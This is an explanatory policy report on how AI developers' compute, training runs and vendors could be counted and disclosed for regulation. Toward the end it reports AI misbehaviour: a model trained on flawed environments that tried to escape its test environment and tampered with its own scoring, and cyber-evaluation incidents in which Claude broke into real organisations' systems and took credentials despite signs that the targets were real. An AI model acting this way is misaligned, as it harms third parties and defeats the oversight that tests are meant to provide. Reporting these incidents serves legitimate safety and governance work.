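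A regulator could ask for all three reports and still avoid counting chips twice. Each report would list blocks of chips, with the owner, operator, user and dates for each block. Only the users' entries would count toward developers' totals. A separate national total could use only the owners' entries. Resellers would name their customers and add nothing to either total.

Providers' and developers' reports can be compared in GPU-hours. Suppose a provider has 50,000 chips, or 16.8 million GPU-hours over two weeks. Developer A reserves 30,000 of the chips, or 10.08 million GPU-hours. Developer B buys 3.36 million GPU-hours on demand, and the provider uses or leaves idle the remaining 3.36 million. If developer B reported only 2.36 million, the provider or developer B would have to explain the missing million. The same chips can appear in several records as long as the records identify them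 the same way.

### Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out the most detailed scheme so far for reporting how a developer uses its compute. Its eventual aim is to slow the development of more capable AI by moving compute to other uses. Reporting comes first because a limit on research compute is of little use if nobody knows how much there is.

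Each company would keep a database of "all the compute (measured in GPU-hours) that the company uses". Read in its ordinary sense, this wording counts chips by who uses them, so it includes chips the company rents and excludes chips it owns but rents out. The scheme also has a category for idle chips, including new racks that have not started work, so it covers some compute that the company has but isn't using.

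Every job gets an entry with its GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. One entry in Dean and Larsen's illustration is a training job that used 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s. The other details depend on the type of work:

- For research and development, the company records the code and datasets. It also records which AI agent started the job, if one did, and any further jobs or agents that the job started.
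- For inference, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. It keeps the transcript too, unless the customer has a zero-data-retention arrangement, under which the company doesn't store what the customer sends.
- When its own staff or systems use a model, it also records any AI research jobs that they launch from there.
- For monitoring, in which one model checks the work of another, it records which jobs the monitor was watching.

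The links between jobs matter because AI agents now do much of the work at AI companies. Without these links, an agent's research project could look like thousands of unrelated chatbot queries.

The company then converts the GPU-hours for different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. A wrong conversion ratio can greatly change research's share of the total. Suppose a developer spends 40 million H100-hours on research and 60 million Trainium2-hours on serving customers. At 0.66 H100-equivalents per Trainium2, research is about 50% of the total. At the mistaken ratio of 1.3, which compares Trainium2's 8-bit speed with the H100's 16-bit speed, it is about 34%. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their conversion ratios so that outsiders could catch such mistakes.

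Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Examples are experiments on algorithms, generating or filtering data, training, and the company's own use of models for any of these. Dean and Larsen admit there are many borderline cases. They think the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute outside that category.

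The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, including new racks, spare machines it keeps ready in case others fail, and machines that were out of service.

Finally, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. The table shows Dean and Larsen's example company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
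| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other serving of customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The second row counts as capabilities work, so the full capabilities share falls from 66% to 20%. This row deals with a problem identified in an earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which would require developers to spend a minimum share of their compute, such as 70%, on outside customers. A developer could meet the minimum and still train its next model on records of what those customers did. AI Futures Project would have developers agree not to do this, whereas Dean and Larsen would allow it but count the compute as capabilities work.

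The published report would also explain the method, estimate the error rate and describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. The company would choose these projects at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. If mislabelled projects made up 10% of the compute outside that category, 30 independent draws would have about a 4% chance of missing them all. If a mislabelled project were drawn, someone would still have to recognise it from its description.

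Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first put the disclosure in the frontier AI framework that California's SB 53 already requires. They want companies to move it as soon as possible to a document where false statements carry serious penalties, such as a financial report. Penalties would probably make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully, but executives could still lie, or staff could hide work from them. Companies could also do research on outside compute or label research as something else, so Dean and Larsen recommend that companies explicitly deny both practices in each report. An outside auditor would check the disclosure, and Dean and Larsen think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

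### The effect of leaving compute out

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade nearly any limit on AI research by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. How much this matters depends on how strict the limit is.

Suppose a developer does not declare compute equal to 10% of its declared total and spends all of it on capabilities research. If the declared total is 100 units and the declared research share is 64%, the true share is 74 units out of 110, or about 67%. If the declared share is 20%, the true share is 30 out of 110, or about 27%. In general, if the declared share is *s* and the missing compute is a fraction *u* of the declared total, the true share is (*s* + *u*) / (1 + *u*).

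| Declared research share | True share with 10% left out | Increase in research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 67% | 16% |
| 20% | 27% | 50% |
| 15% | 23% | 67% |

The last row matters because Larsen and Dean discuss a 15% cap in the blog version of their proposal. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves itself) by a year. The delay would presumably be shorter if research compute were two-thirds higher than declared. Even a developer that declared only 10% would break the cap if its missing compute came to about 6% of the declared total.

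The missing chips could also be enough for a large project. If a developer has a million H100-equivalents and 10% are missing, those 100,000 are enough to pass the 10^26 threshold within a month. Without a limit, the developer would have little reason to hide them, because its declared research share would be high anyway.

A cap on shares also gives developers a reason to overreport some kinds of compute. In the "after" example, 51% of compute serves customers without feeding into training. If half of this runs on partners' clouds and the developer leaves it out, its capabilities share rises from 20% to about 27%, although its research has not changed. The developer would therefore want to count as much of its partners' compute as it could. Idle chips would also lower the share. If a company with 100,000 chips took delivery of another 33,000 without switching them on, its capabilities share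 would fall from 20% to about 15%. Basing the cap on active compute, or adding a limit in GPU-hours to the percentage limit, could avoid this.

### What compute providers can see

Companies that rent out chips hold much of the evidence about them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these compute providers should keep records for regulators, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. The providers would also secure the machines, check what large customers say about their work and, in some cases, cut off customers that break the rules. The proposal targets the few customers that use enough compute to build frontier models, so it would not affect ordinary cloud customers.

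Providers know who pays the bill and have basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to work out how much compute a job has used. In training, thousands of chips typically exchange data in a regular pattern for weeks, while the inference load rises and falls with customer demand.

If a compute provider sees a customer use 20,000 H100s continuously for 30 days, it can calculate that the customer used 14.4 million GPU-hours. At 40% of peak speed, that is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Even at full speed it would be about 5 × 10^25, so the provider can tell that this work alone did not reach the 10^26 threshold, without reading any of the customer's code. But it can't see what the customer does elsewhere. Anthropic has at least seven suppliers of computing power, and none of them could calculate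 its total. A regulator would have to combine their records.

Providers also usually can't tell what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues suggest that a technique called confidential computing might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but they say it needs more research.

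### Know-your-customer rules

Know-your-customer rules require a business to identify its customers. The US government has tried several times to apply them to computing power. In January 2021 an executive order required the Commerce Department to propose such rules for cloud companies, mainly because foreign hackers were renting American servers, according to BIS. President Biden added AI as a concern in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, and Commerce proposed a rule addressing both concerns in January 2024.

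Cloud companies would have had to identify their foreign customers and report any transaction they knew could result in a foreign customer training a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, "knowledge" included being aware of a high probability, so a company couldn't avoid the duty by refusing to check.

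The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected to the amount of personal information involved. Its *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* lists names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and the time and IP address of each visit to an account. The group argued that a US law on stored communications bars providers from handing over some of this information without a subpoena or other legal process. It also warned that the description of the models was vague enough to include many ordinary ones. The privacy objection is weaker for a rule that covers only companies renting tens of thousands of chips, because most of the records would be about businesses rather than individuals.

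The proposal never took effect, as far as the public record shows. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce issued in the last days of the Biden administration, directed cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if they were helping to train certain advanced models for companies from most foreign countries. Commerce never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

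Customer checks have since returned through export controls. Under a January rule (Federal Register, 2026), some chip exports to China are allowed only if the recipient screens for unauthorised remote users. The November rule goes further, because exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including who owns those customers. If a data centre won't provide this information, the exporter must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not in itself an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

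These measures concern foreign customers, so a regulator could not use them to learn how much of Amazon's compute Anthropic uses. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the 2023 order's approach to cover American customers above a high compute threshold. A regulator would then have a second set of figures to compare with those from a developer that rents its chips.

### When the provider is also the developer

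Google, Meta and SpaceX each build their own models on their own chips, so this work involves no rental contract and no outside supplier with separate records. Heim and colleagues say that such a company should not be able to escape the rules by calling its use "internal" or by failing to identify itself as a customer. They therefore count companies that supply compute mainly to themselves as compute providers.

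That settles whether the rules apply, but a regulator would still have to rely on one company's report of how much compute went into its models. One remedy is to require the company to treat its AI lab as a customer, with an account, a record of GPU-hours and an internal bill. This fits existing practice at Google, which already rations scarce computing power between projects. Hindustan Times reports that the company cut the amount available to one of the researcher Noam Shazeer's teams in favour of another project. A company that makes such decisions presumably records them.

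Internal accounts would also help separate model development from the company's other work. Meta uses AI chips to choose which posts to show people, and Google uses them in search and advertising. The November export rule excludes computing access used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest things to users, but a company has to file a notice with BIS to use the exclusion. A rule on frontier developers could do something similar. It would need to require a new entry whenever the company switched chips from recommendations to model training, because the company could do that without buying, renting or moving any machines.

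## How much of the work behind a model counts towards it?

Chip records can show how much computing a developer did in total, but a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP applies to one model at a time, so a regulator also has to know which computing jobs count towards each model. Few models come from a single run. Developers abandon runs that go wrong, use older models to write training text, and often start from an existing model.

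Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters (its internal numbers) on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the final run uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Another model, with 1 trillion parameters, generated half of those tokens. Generating text takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so generating them used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer also used 1 × 10^25 FLOP on versions that it discarded and 3 × 10^25 FLOP on training a "teacher" model for the new model to imitate.

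Counting only the final run gives a total of 0.6 × 10^26, which is below the threshold in the US state laws, while counting all four items gives 1.2 × 10^26, which is above it. Even the larger total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model that wrote the text, and that model may have had a teacher of its own, so any counting rule needs a cutoff.

### Work outside the final run

During a long run, developers regularly save copies of the model. If a run goes wrong after 4 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer restarts from a copy saved at 3 × 10^25, the finished model's weights retain the earlier work but not the last 1 × 10^25 FLOP before the restart. Developers also create branches on purpose, by training several versions from the same copy with different settings and keeping the best one.

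Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. It accounted for about 25% of the pre-training compute budget of Microsoft's phi-4, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI and staff of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) The paper describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme case. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the data, so Microsoft's own training records would not include all of the computing behind phi-4. Models can also filter data, add reasoning steps to simple problems, or build whole training environments, as they did for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

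In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to match the outputs of a larger "teacher." For each token, the teacher provides a score for every possible next token, which gives the student more information than the single correct answer would. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Meta later distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Counting only the student's own training would leave out most of the work that made it good.

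After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and learns from scores. The scores often come from a separate reward model, which also needs training. When the EU was drafting its AI Act, pre-training took 90–99% of training compute, so how a rule treated the rest mattered little. Later stages now take a larger share. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on them, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission.

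Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Searching for a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. The search produced the training data, so counting only the updates to the model would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Language models increasingly learn from their own attempts at problems, which raises the same difficulty.

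### The Frontier Model Forum's method

The large AI developers have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which published a counting method in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* treats training compute as a temporary stand-in for what a model can do, and would prefer thresholds based on abilities. It therefore tries to count the operations that make the finished model more capable, and to keep the paperwork manageable. Its main recommendations are:

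- **Precision:** every operation counts the same, whether the chip uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, because the number of operations is the main driver of a model's abilities.
- **Method:** a developer may calculate the total from the model's design or from chip time. The design-based method is more precise, but chip time may be enough to show that a model is nowhere near a threshold.
- **Recomputation:** developers sometimes repeat a calculation because storing the result would take too much memory. The repeats don't count, since they add nothing to the model's abilities.
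- **Discarded branches:** these don't count, because the final model does not explicitly include information from them.
- **Combined models:** if a developer joins several models and trains them further together, all their compute counts. A chatbot and a separately trained safety filter remain two models.
- **Small approximations:** a developer may leave out minor operations if the total changes by less than 5%.
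- **Variants:** if several versions of one model pass the threshold, the developer reports only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months, because assessing every version would cost a lot and reveal little more.

The brief does not mention synthetic data or distillation, but its rule on combined models would probably exclude a teacher's training because the developer trains the teacher and student separately. In the example, the narrow count of 0.6 × 10^26 also leaves out the synthetic data.

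Several of these recommendations are hard to fault. Counting recomputation would penalise a developer for having chips with less memory, and counting a safety filter would give developers a reason not to build one. But Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue that the Forum's method creates loopholes. They would treat companies in formal partnership as one developer, and they want accounting rules that are hard to game, do not discourage safety work, and produce the same result across companies and countries.

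Under the rule on discarded branches, a developer that trains ten versions of a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP each and releases the best one reports only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, though it used 2 × 10^26. The nine rejected versions are not in the final weights, but the developer needed them to know which version to keep. The Forum's reason for excluding discarded branches is much stronger for an experiment that failed than for these versions.

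Reporting only the best variant causes a different problem, because the developer may decide what "best" means. A version that is slightly worse overall could be much better at breaking into computers. The Forum would allow extra reports on such versions but leave them to the developer's discretion.

### Where the EU draws the line

The EU has the most detailed official counting rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what to count. They do not bind the courts, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the act. The Commission has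 been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

Generally, all compute that contributes to a model's abilities counts. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10. In the example, if the developer had to generate 100 trillion tokens to get 10 trillion good ones, generating all 100 trillion would take 2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times as much as the final run.

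Developers may leave out:

- synthetic data that anyone can obtain, because it may be impossible to tell from other public text;
- tests of the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- experiments that help only through what humans learn from them;
- the training of teachers and reward models;
- recomputation to save memory.

The exclusion for experiments depends on human learning, so it may work less well over time. An AI agent could run a thousand small experiments and use the results to set up the final run without any human learning anything. Read literally, the exclusion would cover experiments run by a researcher but not the same experiments run by an agent. Few developers would find that sensible, and even fewer keep records that separate the two.

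The guidelines also count the compute that produced another model's weights if a developer builds on those weights, whether by merging them with others or by starting a new training run from them. But they don't count the other model's training if the developer only trains a new model to imitate its outputs. A developer that wanted to stay below 10^25 FLOP would therefore have a reason to imitate a large model's outputs instead of building on its weights.

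There may be less to gain from this when the teacher and student belong to the same company. The European Commission treats everything that a provider develops downstream of a large pre-training run as the same model, and lists distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. A student might therefore share its teacher's obligations even though its own compute count excludes the teacher's, but this reasoning doesn't apply when the teacher belongs to another company.

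Erben and colleagues wrote their study to inform these rules, but they propose a somewhat different test. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's search would count under this test because its games were useful mainly to the version of the program that played them. They would exclude ordinary synthetic text because another developer could reuse it, just as it could reuse a book, though they acknowledge that the preamble to the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the things to count. They would also exclude discarded branches, which they regard as adding to general knowledge in the field. For a fixed teacher model, they would exclude the compute used to train it but include the compute used to run it.

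The table applies each approach to the example, in units of 10^25 FLOP. It leaves out the compute used to run the teacher and assumes that the synthetic data is private and reusable.

| Work | Narrow count | Erben and colleagues | EU guidelines | Full count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Synthetic data | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Discarded branches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Training the teacher | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
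| Total | 6 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

Only the full count passes 10^26. All four counts pass the EU's threshold of 10^25, so in Europe the counting rule would matter for a model that used a tenth of the compute. That model's total under the guidelines would be 0.8 × 10^25, just below the threshold.

A full count also needs a rule for how much of a teacher's training compute to count towards each of its students. If the teacher in the example has five students and the developer divides the teacher's training compute equally among them, each student receives 0.6 × 10^25, and the example model's total falls from 1.2 × 10^26 to 0.96 × 10^26. The developer could therefore bring a model below the threshold by making more students. Counting all of the teacher's training compute towards every student avoids this. Adding the students' totals together would then overstate the developer's compute, but deciding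 whether one model passes a threshold doesn't require adding them.

### Errors in the estimate

A developer can follow the right counting rule and still miscalculate its training compute. The European Commission accepts two methods of estimating it. One uses chip time and speed, and the other, used in the example, multiplies out from the numbers of parameters and training tokens. Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the developer should count only those.

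Erben and colleagues examined 23 cases in which the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Suppose one method gives 0.8 × 10^26 and the other 1.12 × 10^26. A developer free to choose would report the lower figure. Erben and colleagues would require both figures and use their geometric mean (the square root of their product), here about 0.95 × 10^26. The model would still be below the threshold, but the regulator would know that it was close.

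The Commission lets the developer choose a method, provided the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. In the smaller version of the example, the true total could therefore be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, even though the estimate is 0.8 × 10^25. The developer has to document its assumptions, so a regulator could at least ask why it chose them.

A developer has to estimate the total compute before the main run starts, which adds to the uncertainty. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. If the first estimate is below that, the developer must keep tracking the total, because later fine-tuning can raise it above 10^25.

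### Fine-tuning in the state laws

California and New York count the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Under these laws, a model that took 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and 0.2 × 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning is a frontier model, even if the two stages were a year apart.

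The definition does not mention synthetic data, teachers or discarded branches. A developer could argue that generating text with one model is not part of training another, and a regulator could answer that the text had no other purpose. Until California or New York settles the point, the developer in the example can reasonably argue for a figure of 0.6 × 10^26, and its lawyers would presumably advise it to use that figure.

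### When another company changes the model

Developers often publish a model's weights, and other companies then train the model further. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company generally becomes the provider of the modified model, and so responsible for it, if the further training uses more than a third as much compute as training the original model did.

If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a company that adds 1.1 × 10^25 becomes a provider, and one that adds 0.9 × 10^25 usually does not. The threshold scales with the original model's compute because a given change takes more compute on a larger model. A company that cannot find or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. So if the original developer keeps its compute secret, a company that modifies the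 model may become a provider after using much less compute.

The new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to pose it too, and the new provider takes on the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

A chain of small changes is harder to deal with. Suppose three unrelated companies modify the same 3 × 10^25 FLOP model in turn, each adding 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The final model's training compute is 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the original amount, but none of the three companies passed the one-third threshold. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still treat one of them as the provider if the model's abilities or risks had changed significantly. But the Commission would have to find out about the model some other way, since none of the companies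 would have had to report it.

If a company has a contractor develop a model and then sells the model under its own name, the company is the provider. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original developer's online service, the European Commission would consider who controls the weights, among other things, to decide whether the customer or the developer made the change.

The American laws have no one-third rule. Suppose a small firm downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and fine-tunes it with 10^22 FLOP. The result is still a frontier model, because the compute from the original run counts towards it. In California and New York, the firm can argue that its own use of compute is far below the threshold. The Illinois definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention the developer's own use, so the firm would have to argue that fine-tuning someone else's model is not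 training one. The legislature probably meant that, but the firm would have no number to check, as it would under the EU's rule.

### Capable models below the threshold

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many had used far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. The disclosure came in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer responding to an OpenAI proposal about how developers might limit the pace of progress.

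Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of those models advanced the frontier of AI abilities and that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Developers normally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so a regulator that relied on outside estimates could have wrongly placed these models above the compute threshold.

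This weakens the case for 10^26 as a boundary around the most capable models. The state laws still cover Anthropic, because a developer needs only one model above the threshold to be a frontier developer. But developers have to publish a report on release only for frontier models, so a very capable Claude model could be exempt while a weaker model from a less efficient rival was covered. McCandlish adds that relying on this threshold alone had already left regulation unable to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

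Counting more of the work behind a model would catch only some of the models that a narrow count misses. In the example, the full count is double the narrow count. That would put a model at 0.6 × 10^26 over the threshold, but not one at 0.2 × 10^26, unless the work behind it was much more extensive. If a model is capable because its developer found a better algorithm, counting more of its history may add very little to its total.

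Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold instead. It called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower figure would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and regulators can examine only so many. Anthropic's proposal is less open to this objection because it covers only large developers, but it would still include their older and weaker models.

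Epoch AI defends compute thresholds for the more modest purpose of picking out models that deserve a closer look. Developers allocate compute before training begins, an auditor can check it afterwards, and the figures are roughly comparable between companies. A threshold used this way can still work if some harmless models exceed it. Capable models below it are a more serious problem, because nobody looks at them. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company as a whole, which would remove the need to assign each job to a model, but the jobs would still have to be counted.

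Pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, also misses some of the work behind a model. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers compare this loss. It reflects better pre-training algorithms, because better predictions lower the loss however much compute the developer used. But it does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, according to IT之家. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3, at 0.876 against 0.902, but a lower score, at 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

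Training compute includes reinforcement learning, but a simple total counts it the same as any other training. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training behind o1 probably took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. That training, along with longer reasoning before answering, raised the score on a set of difficult science questions from 48% to 77%. If GPT-4o had used 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP, o1's total by that estimate would have been no more than 0.88 × 10^26, still below the threshold.

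## Which vendors and data pipelines belong inside?

Records of chips and jobs leave out the material that a developer trains on and the outside firms that supply it. The data pipeline is the steps a developer takes to gather, buy, generate and filter data and feed it into training. Vendors can be involved at almost every step, and their effect on a model's behaviour can range from slight to large.

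### From source to training run

| Step | Who supplies it | What the supplier can change |
|---|---|---|
| Web collection | The developer's own crawler, or an archive such as Common Crawl | Which facts, languages and opinions the model meets |
| Licensed data | Publishers and data brokers | How much the model knows about particular subjects |
| Human annotation | Firms that recruit people to write and grade answers | What the model treats as a good answer |
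| Training environments | Firms that build simulated tasks and the programs that score them | Which habits earn the model a high score |
| User conversations | The developer's customers | Skill at common requests, and tone |
| Model-generated data | The developer's older models, or another company's model | Almost anything, including copied mistakes |

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. Anthropic says its crawler, ClaudeBot, collects public pages and obeys site owners who ask it to stay away. The owner of one website has very little influence on a model trained on trillions of words. A web archive has more influence, because a developer that relies on it inherits its gaps.

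A list of data sources can be incomplete. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists five for the company: crawling, its own products, licensing, human annotation and data from its own models. Anthropic's notice on model training adds datasets that other organisations have made openly available. Its privacy pages say that the user data includes chats and coding sessions that customers allow Anthropic to use.

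Annotation firms supply much less text than the web does, but they affect behaviour more directly. If a model trains on 20 trillion tokens, and 2 billion of those are answers that experts wrote or graded, the answers make up 0.01% of the total but may largely determine how the model responds to a medical question. One such firm, Mercor, recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026).

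A small number of flawed training environments can do a lot of damage. If the scoring program has a flaw, the model can learn to cheat instead of doing the task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company froze changes to its environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat. Anthropic later trained a large model on 80 real environments with such flaws. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked simulated outside companies and tampered with its own scoring. Before this training, the model did not go nearly as far.

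This is good evidence that bad environments can change a model's character. It is weaker evidence about any one vendor, because Anthropic chose the 80 environments for their flaws, and a few bad environments among many good ones would presumably have less effect. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the flawed environments came from outside the company.

The developer filters and mixes all this material before training, which limits what a supplier can do. How much it limits them depends on how easily the developer can check their work. Software can remove spam from a bought dataset, but the developer needs another doctor to check whether a doctor graded answers correctly.

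### Four criteria for including a vendor

An **access** criterion covers vendors that can reach the model's weights or the developer's internal systems. A regulator could check it with account lists, permissions and records of who enters the data centre. It suits security rules, but "internal systems" is loose enough that a broad reading includes the company that supplies the payroll software.

The **influence on training** criterion covers vendors whose work changes the weights. The evidence would be training records that link each dataset and environment to the runs that used it. Size is a poor guide to influence, as the 0.01% example shows. A developer could estimate influence better by training two small models, one with the vendor's data and one without, and comparing them, though small models don't always predict how large ones behave.

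A test based on **difficulty of replacement** would include vendors whose failure would stop the developer's work. Bank regulators consider this because a bank has to keep taking payments. It matters less for AI safety. A developer can replace an annotation firm in a week, but the firm may already have exposed the developer's secrets.

**Share of spending** is the easiest criterion to audit, because invoices record it. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year, including $8 billion on a cloud company, $200 million on an annotation firm and $5 million on an outside tester. It also uses a free open-source library, which is shared code that anyone can download. A 5% threshold would include only the cloud company, and a 1% threshold would add the annotation firm. The threshold would have to fall to 0.05% to include the tester, and it would then probably include irrelevant vendors such as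 caterers too. The library would fall below any threshold because it is free.

| Criterion | Cloud company | Annotation firm | Outside tester | Open-source library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes, the weights are on its machines | Usually not, but it may see unreleased datasets and training plans | Usually not, but it runs unreleased models | Its authors have none, but their code runs inside the developer's systems |
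| Influence on training | Little | Large | Little, unless the developer trains on the results | Little, if the code works properly |
| Difficulty of replacement | High | Moderate | Moderate, as few firms do this work | Depends on how much other software relies on it |
| Share of spending | 80% | 2% | 0.05% | 0% |

Read literally, the four criteria could leave two gaps that mattered in 2026. They would often exclude the tester, and the access criterion would also exclude the library if it covered only people with accounts and not the software they install.

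### The misconfigured test environment

Irregular is a security company that tests unreleased models for several large developers. In one kind of test, a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about whether the test machines had internet access. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no access, but the machines were connected, and Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

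In the most serious case, which involved four runs, Claude obtained passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another case, 15 outside systems ran harmful code that Claude had published. The first two organisations Anthropic contacted had not noticed anything.

Anthropic found three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in July. In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator, it discovered that its search had missed a set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, including training environments and other kinds of test, and found no other cases as serious. All four incidents came from tests that the same partner had built.

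OpenAI learned of its own case from Irregular on 29 July, two days after Anthropic told Irregular about the problem. A fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one, according to OpenAI (2026).

The companies' accounts differ on how far the fault extended. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario and says its customers' later disclosures concern the same issue. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. If one scenario was at fault, only customers who used it need to check their past tests, but every customer should check if the fault was in how Irregular connected its machines. An outsider can't tell where the fault was without records of which settings each test used.

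Both the vendor's mistake and the models' behaviour contributed to the incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes it as a problem in the testing supply chain, with three labs and one vendor, rather than four separate model failures. Anthropic at first leaned towards the same view, but its later assessment found that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had taken reckless actions to finish the task. The developer was still responsible for how the models used the opportunity that the vendor's mistake created.

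A separate incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests unreleased models. The institute had allowed internet access so that the test would resemble a real attack. Of the 19 events it identified, two involved an OpenAI model and the rest models from another lab. A rule that defined vendors as paid suppliers could exclude the institute, although it did much the same work as Irregular.

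None of this required access to weights or to the developer's own network. Anthropic says the tests ran on separate machines that could not reach its sensitive systems or customer data. The access criterion should therefore also include anyone who runs an unreleased model or a model with its safeguards reduced. Anthropic has since taken a similar approach by asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices.

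### Data suppliers and business software

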